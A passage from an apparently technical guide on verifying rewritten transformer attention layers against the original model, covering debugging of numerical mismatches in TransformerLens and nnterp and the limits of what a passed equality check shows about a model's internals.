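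A mistake in the residual stream normally affects every later block, so the tester can compare the residual stream halfway through the model, then repeat this in whichever half contains the first disagreement. Locating the faulty block takes at most four comparisons for 12 blocks and seven for 80.

Rounding differences also grow with depth, so the start of a small mistake is hard to locate in fp32 and easier to find in fp64. Another option is to feed each block of the rewritten model the original's `hidden_states[i]`, so that differences from earlier blocks don't carry over.

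Feeding each block separately is especially useful for mixture-of-experts models, because a tiny rounding difference can make the router send a token to a different sub-network, and the results then differ far more. For Mixtral in half precision, TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a standard deviation of about 0.002 for the absolute logit error. It recommends skipping weight processing or using a more precise format. Comparing the router's choices would show directly whether a token had switched sub-networks.

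Varying the input length also helps locate the mismatch. TransformerLens recommends testing one token first, then 5 to 10, then longer texts, because most bugs in its model adapters appear with one token. In a layer without attention sinks, a single token can't test the scores. If such a layer receives the correct residual stream for that token but its attention output is wrong, the cause is in the normalization, the values or the output matrix. If one token passes and ten fail, the scores and the mask are the first places to look.

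The guide's ready-made code compares the logits for only one token, so passing it is just a starting point.

### Separating the forward pass from weight processing

A mismatch may come from the forward pass or from weight processing such as folding and centering. Running the comparison on the raw weights first separates these two causes. In TransformerLens, `enable_compatibility_mode(no_processing=True)` provides the older hook names without changing any weights. If the outputs differ from Hugging Face's in this mode, the forward pass contains a mistake, and processing the weights would only make it harder to find.

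If the raw version agrees and the processed one doesn't, the tester can re-enable the options `fold_ln`, `center_writing_weights`, `center_unembed` and `fold_value_biases` one at a time. The first option that introduces a difference is the place to look, according to TransformerLens.

The comparison should use log-probabilities, because `center_unembed` changes the raw logits even when it is implemented correctly. Keeping each option on while adding the next also helps, because some mistakes appear only when options are combined. For example, an error in `fold_value_biases` may have no effect until `fold_ln` has created value biases.

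The model has to be reloaded before every trial. According to TransformerLens, the processing overwrites the weights, the library cannot undo it, and a second call repeats the centering.

### Symptoms and their causes

TransformerLens lists common symptoms with their likely causes, in order of frequency. The table includes those that concern attention and normalization, and adds an explanation of why each cause produces its symptom.

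| Symptom | Likely cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logits wrong everywhere, but queries, keys and values close | Wrong base or scaling of the rotary embedding | The rotation comes after the recorded queries and keys, so the error starts in the scores |
| Queries, keys and values match, but the attention output drifts | Wrong number of key-value heads, or a wrong division into heads | The full matrices are correct, but the program combines a query with another head's key |
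| Residual stream off by a constant factor | Missing offset in RMSNorm | Some models store the gain minus 1, so the program must add 1 before multiplying |
| Attention pattern collapses onto one token | Missing cap on the scores | Large scores stay far apart, and the softmax gives almost all the weight to the largest |
| Normalized vectors off by a tiny amount | Wrong attribute name for the constant $\epsilon$ | The program doesn't find the model's value and may use a default |
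| Drift related to biases | Code that expects biases the model doesn't have | Llama models have no attention biases, so the processing must treat a missing bias as zero |
| Drift only after switching on compatibility mode | Missing special case for models that normalize layer outputs or use latent attention | The usual hook reads a different point in the residual stream, or has no counterpart |

If two tokens have scores of 60 and 55, the second receives 0.7% of the weight without a score cap. A cap of 50 turns the scores into 41.7 and 40.0, which raises the second token's weight to 16%.

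The third symptom is only roughly a constant factor, because the factor is the same for every token but varies between coordinates. If a model stores a gain of 1.5 as 0.5, leaving out the offset reduces that coordinate to a third of its correct value, while a stored value of 1 reduces its coordinate to half.

Many of these causes are settings rather than weights, so comparing $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ directly won't reveal them. TransformerLens' adapters can read a Hugging Face setting only if someone has copied it into the library's own configuration. The guide's list of settings to copy includes the sliding window, the score cap, and `query_pre_attn_scalar`, which Gemma 2 and 3 use instead of the head width to scale the scores.

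### From a failed check to a wrong constant

The numbers in this example are invented but consistent with each other, as they would be in a real case. Suppose someone rewrites the first attention layer of a model that uses RMSNorm and has no biases. On 33 tokens, the rewritten layer's output has a relative norm error of about $3\times10^{-4}$ in fp32. That is much more than rounding usually causes in sums of this length, but small enough that a tester might ignore it.

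1. In fp64 the error is still $3\times10^{-4}$, so it isn't rounding.
2. With raw weights the error doesn't change, which rules out weight processing.
3. With a single token it is again $3\times10^{-4}$. The attention weight is 1, so the scores, the mask and the softmax can't be responsible.
4. The residual stream entering the layer matches exactly, but the normalized vector $X$ is off by $3\times10^{-4}$. The mistake is in the normalization.
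5. Dividing the rewritten $X$ by the original gives 1.0003 in every coordinate. A wrong gain would normally produce different ratios in different coordinates.
6. A second token gives a ratio of 1.00015, so the code isn't multiplying everything by a wrong fixed number either. The error depends on the token.

If the two versions use different constants $\epsilon$ in RMSNorm, the ratio between their results for a vector with mean square $m$ is

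$$r = \sqrt{\frac{m+\epsilon_{\text{original}}}{m+\epsilon_{\text{rewrite}}}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad (r^2-1)\,m \approx \epsilon_{\text{original}}-\epsilon_{\text{rewrite}}.$$

The first token has $m = 0.015$, which gives $0.0006 \times 0.015 = 9\times10^{-6}$. The second has $m = 0.030$, which gives $0.0003 \times 0.030 = 9\times10^{-6}$. The two results agree, as they should if the constant is wrong. The model's configuration sets $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, so the rewrite must be using $10^{-6}$. The rewrite's code looked for a setting called `eps`, but Llama-type models store the value as `variance_epsilon`, so the code used its default.

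After correcting the constant, the tester should repeat the whole check, including the run on 33 tokens, because an error of $3\times10^{-4}$ can hide a smaller one. The constant matters most where the residual stream is small, often in the first layers.

### Reimplementing a model or wrapping it

How often anyone needs this search depends on the tool. Until version 3, TransformerLens mapped every supported model into its own transformer implementation, `HookedTransformer`, which gave researchers the same names and hooks for every model. But each new architecture needed new code, and *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes any divergence from Hugging Face's version as "a latent source of bugs". A reimplementation therefore needs the full numerical check for every architecture.

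The alternative is to run the original code and attach hooks to it. NNsight, a library that lets researchers read and change intermediate results in existing models, works this way. Since the original code does the arithmetic, most numerical mismatches can't arise. The drawback is that internal names differ between architectures, so the list of layers is `transformer.h` in GPT-2 but `model.layers` in Llama.

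Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, presents a small library that adds uniform names on top of NNsight for more than 50 model variants. When it loads a model, nnterp tests four things:

- whether the outputs of the model's parts have the expected shapes,
- whether attention weights add up to 1,
- whether changing an intermediate result changes the output,
- whether operations that skip layers preserve causality.

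These tests check whether the library reads and changes the right tensor. They don't compare numbers with a second implementation, since there isn't one. Dumas calls them sanity checks that can miss subtle bugs. nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* adds that a model might transform the attention weights after nnterp reads them but before using them. Access to the attention pattern is off by default. It depends on the details of Hugging Face's code, so a renamed variable in a new release can break it.

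A wrapper can go wrong even when the model's arithmetic is correct. For example, before Transformers 4.54, a Llama or Qwen layer returned a tuple whose first item was the tensor of token vectors. Since that version, it has returned the tensor itself. Dumas reports that this change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

Suppose an experiment reads `output[0][:, -1]` from a layer. In the old version, the layer returns a tuple, so `output[0]` is the tensor and `[:, -1]` selects the last token's vector in every text of the batch. In the new version, the layer returns the tensor itself, so `output[0]` is the first text of the batch and `[:, -1]` selects the last coordinate of each of its tokens. The expression is valid in both versions, so Python raises no error. The release notes, which Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.54.0* reproduces, don't list the new return type under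 breaking changes. nnterp's automatic tests detected the change on the first day.

A comparison of logits between the wrapper and the original would have passed throughout, because the model still computed the right answer. The tester has to check separately that a saved tensor is the one the model uses. An example in nnterp's *Basic Usage* can serve as this check. It saves the output of layer 6, runs the model again while skipping layers 0 to 6, inserts the saved tensor in their place, and compares the logits with those of a normal run. If the library had read the wrong tensor, the remaining layers would receive the wrong input and the logits would normally differ.

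A similar test for attention patterns replaces every head's pattern with the identity matrix, so that each token attends only to itself. In a layer without attention sinks, the output must then equal $\sum_h XW_{OV}^h$ plus the value and output biases. If the output doesn't change at all, the hook is writing to a copy that the model never uses.

TransformerLens 3.0, released in April 2026, also moved to wrapping. Its new `TransformerBridge` keeps Hugging Face's implementation and needs one adapter per architecture. Larson counts 48 supported architectures, compared with roughly two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out. `HookedTransformer` still works in version 3, but TransformerLens' *Contributing* says the next major version will remove it.

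The adapters can still be wrong about which Hugging Face module corresponds to which standard name, or about how to rearrange weights with a different layout. Most entries in the symptom table are adapter mistakes of this kind. TransformerLens therefore compares each adapter's outputs with those of the Hugging Face model before accepting the adapter. A tester who uses `TransformerBridge` as the reference can run the same comparison once for their model.

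Version 3 of TransformerLens also changed which weights a researcher sees. `HookedTransformer` folded LayerNorm and centered the writing weights and the unembedding by default, while `TransformerBridge` loads the raw weights. Users whose analysis depends on the old processing can call `enable_compatibility_mode()`. The attention matrices have the same names and shapes either way, so an old analysis of $W_{QK}$ may run on the new version without an error but give different numbers.

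### What to report

A useful report of the check lets someone else repeat it and see which mistakes it could have missed. It should state:

- the model, the versions of PyTorch, Transformers and any interpretability library, and the hardware;
- the number format of the weights when the program merged them and of the arithmetic afterwards, the attention code and the TF32 setting;
- every weight-processing option that was on;
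- the token IDs or the random seed, with the number and length of the inputs;
- the quantities compared, the layers and heads covered, and any positions left out;
- the largest difference and the relative norm error in fp32 and fp64, with the tolerance and the way the tester chose it;
- the deliberate faults that the tester tried, including any that passed;
- the functions that both versions share, and the features that no input reached.

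For the program above, again with invented results, this fits into a paragraph:

> We compared the factored form of layer 5 (counting from 0) of GPT-2 small with the original, for all 12 heads, on 20 random sequences of 33 tokens (seed 0). We ran the check on a CPU with Transformers 4.57, PyTorch 2.9 and eager attention, and merged the raw weights in the format of each run. The largest difference in any head's output was 5 × 10⁻⁶ in fp32 and 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ in fp64, and the relative norm errors were 8 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. We set the fp32 tolerance to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, three times the largest difference between two correct fp32 versions. The check rejected a transposed W_QK, a missing query bias and scores that were 1% too large, but it accepted a change of 0.0001% in one entry of W_V. Both versions use Hugging Face's LayerNorm. We did not test padded inputs or longer sequences.

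## What a passed check shows about the model's internals

A passed check shows that the analyst's matrices compute what the attention layer computes on the tested inputs, so it rules out a faulty rewrite as the source of anything the analyst later finds in them. For example, a list of the tokens that a head promotes would look complete even if the analyst had transposed $W_{OV}$ by mistake, but it wouldn't describe the model.

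Comparisons within a tolerance can also help to identify a model. An activation fingerprint is a short record of intermediate values from a run on known text. Someone who doubts that a server is running the advertised model can repeat the run on a trusted copy and compare the values, with a tolerance wide enough to allow for hardware differences. A model with other weights, or with weights rounded to fewer bits, fails if its values differ by more than that tolerance. Changes that shift the values by less will pass, and a match doesn't show how the model produced the values.

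### Many queries and keys for one $W_{QK}$

Suppose an analyst reports that the 17th query coordinate of some head in GPT-2 small responds to plural nouns. A numerical check of the factored form can't support this, because the same $W_{QK}$ is compatible with endlessly many sets of queries and keys. For any invertible 64 by 64 matrix $M$, replace $W_Q$ with $W_QM$ and $W_K$ with $W_KM^{-\top}$, where $M^{-\top}$ is the transposed inverse. The product stays the same:

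$$(W_QM)(W_KM^{-\top})^\top = W_Q\,MM^{-1}\,W_K^\top = W_{QK}.$$

Likewise, $W_VN$ and $N^{-1}W_O$ give the same $W_{OV}$ for any invertible $N$. (Biases have to change along with their matrices.)

In the hand-worked head the width is 1, so $M$ is a single number. With $M = 10$, $W_Q$ becomes $(10, 20)^\top$ and $W_K$ becomes $(0.1, -0.1)^\top$. Token 2's query changes from 1 to 10, and the two keys change from 1 and −0.5 to 0.1 and −0.05, but the scores are still 1 and −0.5. With $M = 2$, even a bit-for-bit comparison of scores would pass, because doubling or halving a binary floating-point number involves no rounding unless the result falls outside the format's range.

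In GPT-2 small, $M$ and $N$ each hold $64^2 = 4{,}096$ free numbers per head. Across all 144 heads, that makes 1,179,648 numbers, almost 1% of the model's parameters, that someone can change without affecting any prediction. Counting the parameters in one head confirms the figure of 4,096. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ together hold 98,304 numbers, but their product, a 768 by 768 matrix of rank 64, has only $64 \times (768 + 768 - 64) = 94{,}208$ degrees of freedom, which is 4,096 fewer.

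The lengths of queries depend on $M$, and so do the angles between them. In a head of width 2, take the perpendicular queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) and

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The queries become (1, 1) and (0, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. An analyst who groups tokens by the similarity of their queries could therefore get different groups from two models that behave identically. $M$ doesn't affect the dot product of a query with a key or the set of residual-stream directions that the head ignores when it forms queries.

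TransformerLens' page on weight processing calls queries, keys and values "somewhat arbitrary intermediate terms". The library's singular-value refactoring selects one pair of factors, but that choice is a convention.

Rotary embedding removes most of the freedom in $M$. The scores depend on $W_QR_\delta W_K^\top$ for every offset $\delta$, so $M$ must satisfy $MR_\delta M^{-1} = R_\delta$. If all coordinate pairs rotate at different speeds, $M$ can't mix one pair with another. It can only rotate and rescale within each pair, which takes two numbers per pair. Normalizing the queries and keys restricts $M$ differently, by requiring it to preserve lengths. The table gives the freedom that remains in a head of width 64, not counting an overall rescaling that the normalization cancels.

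| Treatment of queries and keys | Allowed $M$ | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in GPT-2 | Any invertible matrix | 4,096 |
| Rotary embedding, 32 different speeds | Rotation and rescaling within each pair | 64 |
| RMSNorm, the same gain for every coordinate | Rotations and reflections | 2,016 |
| RMSNorm, gain products $\Gamma_Q\Gamma_K$ all different in size | Sign flips, and reorderings if the gains move too | 0 |

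In a model with rotary embedding, a claim about a whole pair of coordinates can be meaningful because each pair has its own rotation speed, but a claim about one coordinate of the pair usually isn't. If the model uses RMSNorm with unequal gains, a claim about a single coordinate can be meaningful too, although the coordinate's sign is arbitrary. Rotary embedding and RMSNorm are not applied to the values here, so they don't restrict $N$. In grouped-query attention, all heads in a group must share one $M$ and one $N$.

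The claim about plural nouns can be fixed by restating it in terms of the scores, for example that verbs attend more strongly to plural nouns than to singular ones. Whether that statement is true doesn't depend on $M$. Restating the claim in terms of single entries of $W_{QK}$ wouldn't be enough, because the residual stream has no preferred coordinates either, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Ignoring normalization, one can rotate the residual stream together with all the matrices that read from it or write to it without changing the model's behavior, but every entry of $W_{QK}$ may change. This is one reason they extend the merged matrices to the vocabulary, where each row and column belongs to a particular token.

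### Random weights pass too

The derivation of the factored form holds for any weight values, so a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights would pass the same comparisons as the trained model. The check is equally likely to pass whether a head copies names, tracks grammar or does nothing of interest, so a pass is not evidence for any of these hypotheses.

The hand-worked head also passes the check, although its weights were chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. Its $W_{OV}$ has eigenvalues 0 and −2. Someone who treated the two coordinates as tokens and applied the copying test from the first section might conclude that the head suppresses the tokens it attends to. Their arithmetic would be correct, but the head was never trained, so it has not learned to suppress anything.

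Random weights are a useful control for the interpretation, and Elhage and colleagues used them this way for the eigenvalue test. A large random matrix should have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, many of them complex, and the extended $W_{OV}$ matrices of their randomly initialized model looked like this. The mostly positive eigenvalues in the trained model are therefore evidence of an effect of training. The equality check can't provide this evidence because both models pass it.

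An analyst can run the same control on other measurements. A useful second version shuffles the entries of each trained matrix, which preserves the sizes of the weights, whereas newly initialized weights are often much smaller than trained ones. If a head's supposed role shows up just as clearly in the shuffled model, the measurement isn't detecting anything the model learned.

### The same outputs, different responses to an edit

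Interpretability researchers often test a claim by changing an intermediate value during a run and observing the effect on the output. Two layers that give the same output for every input can respond differently to such a change. The table shows the attention weight from token 2 to token 1 in the hand-worked head, with the original factors and with $M = 10$.

| Edit to token 2's query | Original factors | $M = 10$ |
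|---|---|---|
| None | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Set to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Replaced with the query from an input twice as large | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Raised by 1 | 0.953 | 0.839 |

Setting a whole query to zero, or replacing it with the query from another run, has the same effect in both versions, because $M$ changes the replacement in the same way as the original. Adding a fixed amount to the query has different effects, because adding 1 doubles a query of 1 but increases a query of 10 by only 10%. In wider heads, setting a single coordinate to zero or adding noise of a fixed size causes the same problem.

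Weight processing can change the result of a common experiment, deleting a head, even though the original and processed models make the same predictions with the head in place. Suppose the hand-worked head had a value bias of 1. Its output for token 2 would be (4.365, −2.182), and deleting the head would remove all of it. Folding moves the constant part, (2, −1), into the layer's output bias, so deleting the head then removes only (2.365, −1.182).

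Some interventions carry over to the rewritten layer without further testing. Editing the residual stream before the layer only changes $X$, and an exact rewrite matches the original for every $X$. Overwriting the attention pattern with the same numbers in both forms also gives the same head output, because both forms compute the pattern and use it in the same way. The factored form has no queries, keys or values, so we can't use it to confirm experiments on them.

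An approximation that matches the original layer only on the tested inputs is not guaranteed to match it after an edit, even an edit to $X$. For example, if the approximation holds LayerNorm's $\sigma$ at its recorded value, doubling the residual stream also doubles the normalized vector. The real LayerNorm would leave that vector almost unchanged.

### Decompositions that match by construction

Some methods guarantee agreement with the original by adding whatever is missing. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such method, Anthropic's attribution graphs, which show how a language model arrives at one particular next token.

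1. Train a substitute for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It represents their work through "features", of which only a few are active at a time and many have a recognizable meaning.
2. Run the original model on one prompt. Record its attention patterns and the divisors in its normalizations, and keep both fixed from then on.
3. At every layer and token, compute the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's, and add it back as an error term.
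4. Draw a graph of how the active features, the error terms and the input tokens affect one another and the logits.

After step 3, every activation and every logit matches the original exactly. With $y$ for the true output and $\hat y$ for the transcoder's, the corrected output is

$$\hat y + (y - \hat y) = y.$$

This holds for any $\hat y$, including one that is always zero, so the match says nothing about the transcoder's quality. Ameisen and colleagues state that it doesn't guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms. Without the error terms and the fixed values, the substitute model agrees much less often. In an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder picked the same most likely token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. (These were prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.)

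Ameisen and colleagues compared the mechanisms of the corrected model and the original by perturbing both in the same way. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies then grew considerably from layer to layer. Predictions about single features held up reasonably well. The graph's estimate of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. They therefore treat the graphs as a source of hypotheses that need testing in the original model.

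Two different transcoders can both match the model exactly once error terms correct their outputs, and still lead to different explanations of how it works. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer shows a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version collapses them into features of the first layer. Error terms can also make up most of an explanation. When the model refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malware, nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and nobody could trace the source of the refusal.

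Fixing the attention patterns leaves out why a head attends to one token rather than another, which is what someone studying an attention layer most wants to know. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally" but not why a head attended to it. In small models the explanation is an induction head, which attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

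Weights can be decomposed in the same way. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each weight matrix of a small four-layer language model into many rank-1 matrices, which they call subcomponents. A final matrix $\Delta$ holds the difference between the original matrix and the sum of the subcomponents, so adding $\Delta$ to that sum gives the original exactly, even if the subcomponents are poor.

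Bushnaq and colleagues therefore test the decomposition without $\Delta$. For every token, a second network estimates which subcomponents the model needs, and any combination of the others should be removable.

| Version, without $\Delta$ | Loss | Share of training compute at which the original had this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
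| Only those with an estimated importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The first two losses look almost equal, but near the end of training a model needs a lot of compute for each small improvement. Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the most damaging way to weaken the supposedly unneeded subcomponents. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of this search and 25 after 160, so some of those subcomponents did matter in combination. They doubt that complete robustness to such a search would be desirable. They describe accurate reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of the mechanism.

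The factored form is a stronger result than either of these because it needs no error term. But the comparison shows that when a rewrite appears to match the original perfectly, we should ask whether a useless version would have matched as well.

### Whether a head is the right unit

The factored form gives each head its own $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$, and a check that covers all heads confirms that the model contains these matrices. The check doesn't show whether the model organizes its computation by head, even though having separate matrices makes it natural to look for one job per head.

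A small calculation shows how a job can be spread over two heads. Suppose the next layer needs 60% of some quantity from token 1 and 40% from token 2. One head with the pattern (0.6, 0.4) can deliver this. So can two heads with the patterns (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7), if each passes on half of what it reads:

$$0.5 \times (0.9,\ 0.1) + 0.5 \times (0.3,\ 0.7) = (0.6,\ 0.4).$$

Neither of the two patterns reveals the mixture that the layer produces.

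*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a study for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examines whether trained models do this. The question is hard to settle in ordinary language models because nobody knows the correct computation in advance. A head that analysts can't interpret might do several jobs or be part of a larger group, or the analysts might have divided the model wrongly. The study trains transformers on artificial sequences that several independent hidden processes, or factors, generate together. To predict the next token, the model has to keep a separate estimate for each factor, and the mathematics of the processes determines how each estimate should change.

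An earlier paper, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), found that models represent these estimates separately. Before training, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the model's activations. After training, each factor had its own subspace of about two dimensions, roughly perpendicular to the others. This separation suggests that the attention heads might also divide the work by factor.

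In the ICML study, the required updates determine only what all the heads contribute together, so training can divide the work among them in different ways. Some heads specialize in one factor, some share a factor with other heads, and some contribute to several factors. The arrangement depends on the hidden processes, the number of heads and the course of training. Individual attention maps don't show the combined contribution, so the study combines the attention patterns with the $W_{OV}$ matrices and measures how much the heads together move into each factor's subspace. By this measure, heads that look meaningless individually can together implement exactly the update that theory predicts.

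These are small models trained on artificial data, but Bushnaq and colleagues' work on weight decomposition supports the same conclusion for a model trained on ordinary text. That model's attention subcomponents typically span several heads, and one behavior they trace across heads is attention to the previous token.

Other evidence suggests that heads are reasonable units for some behaviors. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares circuits, the parts of a model that suffice for some behavior, across groups of inputs in the Pythia language models. The circuits differ in structure but share a core that contains most of the heads labeled as induction heads, including all of them in Pythia-1b and seven of eight in Pythia-410m. The labels come from thresholds on attention statistics, so they describe where a head attends more directly than what it does. Still, the same heads recur across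 input groups, which would be surprising if the division into heads were arbitrary for this behavior.

### Weights that are present but hardly matter

A check can confirm an entry of $W_{QK}$ to seven digits without showing that the entry ever affects a prediction. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured how often large weights are unimportant. They trained a one-layer transformer with four heads, 2.9 million parameters, and no normalization or biases. They then multiplied its matrices together until every weight connected two things with a recognizable meaning, each a token, a position, a logit or a feature of a transcoder for the MLP. The expanded model includes the attention heads' merged matrices and has about 331 million "virtual weights". With an error term for the transcoder, it reproduces the original exactly.

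The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". But the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the logits raises the logit of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. The weight is part of the model's computation, but any effect it has makes the prediction worse.

Such interference weights arise because the model has fewer parameters than connections. The direct path alone has 4,096 × 4,096 (16.8 million) connections between tokens, built from two matrices with 2.1 million parameters in total. The model can't set each connection independently, so improving a useful one also changes others. $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ have the same limitation because each is a product of thin matrices.

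Elhage and colleagues noticed a related side effect in their one-layer models. A head that raises the probability of "in mind" and "at bay" after "keep" must also raise the probability of "in bay" and "at mind", because separate matrices determine which tokens it attends to and which tokens it makes more likely.

Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Its *effectiveness* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without it, estimated with the half-variance approximation from the section on tolerances. Its *helpfulness* is the average rise in the loss when they remove it. For the weights from "IN" to the logits, the median size is about a third of the maximum, but the median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the maximum. The weight to "utions" is about three orders of magnitude less effective than the best weights from the same token.

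Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the same share by size raised the loss far more. Size is sometimes a good guide, though. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights are helpful and predict the bytes that begin Chinese characters.

Two large weights can also cancel. One feature in the study fires on line breaks in repeated blocks of code, but its largest incoming weights come from token positions. Position information reaches the feature both directly and through attention, and the two contributions add up to nearly a constant. An analyst who read only the direct weights would wrongly conclude that the feature depends strongly on position.

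The clean-up has limits. In a random sample, 47.6% of the virtual weights were helpful on average, so even a perfect filter might leave tens of millions of weights to interpret in a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and features are the wrong terms in which to express the computation. They also note that removing a virtual weight doesn't correspond to any edit of the original parameters. The hand-worked head shows why. Setting the last entry of its $W_{QK}$ to zero gives

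$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 2 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 2, and no query and key matrices of width 1 can produce it.

### Effects below the noise floor

Rounding limits what an analyst can measure even in a correct rewrite. If two correct versions of a model differ by 0.0002 in some logit, an experiment that changes that logit by 0.0001 hasn't shown an effect. The experiment's edit also causes rounding differences, because every later operation rounds slightly different numbers. Logits stored in bf16 are often too coarse to show an effect of 0.004.

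Rounding error in GPT-2 can be measured by multiplying a head's query weights and biases by 3 and dividing its key weights and biases by 3. In exact arithmetic the two changes cancel, so any change in the logits comes from rounding. A factor of 2 wouldn't work because it normally leaves every bit of the attention scores unchanged. An experiment's effects should be well above this rounding error before anyone interprets them.

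Averaging over many tokens can reveal an effect too small to see on a single token, if the rounding errors are independent and average to zero. Over 10,000 tokens, the noise in the average is then about 100 times smaller. Repeating a single input usually doesn't help, because the rounding errors are the same each time.

Merged matrices contain rounding errors. When a program multiplies the factors in fp32, the stored $W_{QK}$ of a GPT-2 small head will normally have 768 nonzero singular values, although the exact product has at most 64. The first 64 describe the head, and the other 704 come from rounding and are perhaps $10^{-7}$ times the largest singular value or smaller. A decomposition function returns singular vectors for all 768, but those after the 64th have no meaning.

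### What causal tests and proofs add

Causal tests address several of these limits. If removing a head damages a behavior in the trained model but has no effect in a model with random weights, the result gives the analyst evidence the equality check couldn't. Such tests also show which weights affect the behavior.

A passed check doesn't establish what a component does. In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) names three findings that researchers often use to support a claim about a head's role: removing the head damages a behavior, its activation linearly encodes the relevant information, and restoring the activation repairs the damage. As the title indicates, all three can hold while a stronger test of transfer fails.

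*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that the overlap between the circuits for two tasks also depends on the technique for scoring components. With a technique called RelP, the shared part makes up 11 to 31% of the two circuits combined, less than with the alternative.

Even perfect results on such tests might not single out one explanation. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely, and Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply this idea to explanations of neural networks. They trained networks small enough that every possible circuit could be examined. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

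They first found 85 circuits that give the right answers with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they counted the ways to read its neurons as logic gates consistently with their activations, and found 536 on average, or 45,543 in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons whose values could stand for each algorithm's intermediate steps. A match required that overwriting those neurons change the output exactly as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

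As the width of the hidden layers went from 2 to 5, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 for the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one circuit with exactly one reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, but didn't bring it down to one.

It is unclear how far this applies to attention layers in language models, because the networks have no attention and their tasks are tiny. A larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, so size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. But different circuits needn't mean different mechanisms, as the shared induction heads in the Pythia models suggest. Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that an explanation needs only to predict and control behavior,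 in which case several may be acceptable. Their result doesn't weaken the numerical check, but more than one explanation may remain even after a perfect numerical check and a perfect causal test.

A proof is a higher standard than a numerical check. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses an explanation of a model to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general procedure, in which a verifier program takes the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. A better explanation should give a tighter bound, a shorter computation, or both.

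The test case is a one-layer transformer without MLPs that has to return the largest of $K$ numbers. Running the model on every input would also prove its accuracy, but with 64 possible numbers and $K = 4$, there are 16.8 million inputs. An explanation lets the verifier check many inputs together.

A simplified example shows how an error term enters such a proof. Suppose the explanation replaces $W_{QK}$ with a simple matrix $S$ and leaves a remainder $E = W_{QK} - S$. For tokens with vectors $x$ and $y$, the error in the score before scaling is at most

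$$|xEy^\top| \le \lVert x\rVert\,\lVert E\rVert_2\,\lVert y\rVert,$$

where $\lVert E\rVert_2$ is the largest factor by which $E$ can stretch a vector. If $S$ gives the largest number a score of 5 and its nearest rival 3, and the bound on each error is 0.4, then the true gap is at least 1.2. The largest number therefore receives at least 3.3 times as much attention as the rival. If the bound is 1.2, the errors could reverse the order, and the proof fails for this input. In an attribution graph or a weight decomposition, the error term restores perfect agreement however large it is. Here a large remainder costs the explanation its guarantee.

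Gross and colleagues report evidence that understanding the mechanism shortens proofs, and that tighter bounds correlate with more faithful explanations. They also found that errors without recognizable structure are a serious obstacle. The proof has to assume the worst case for each error separately, even if those worst cases can't occur together, so the losses add up. They suggest one remedy, which is to give up the worst-case guarantee and estimate the typical error instead. They couldn't substantially shorten the part of the proof that concerns $W_{OV}$, and they leave models with MLPs or LayerNorm to future work.
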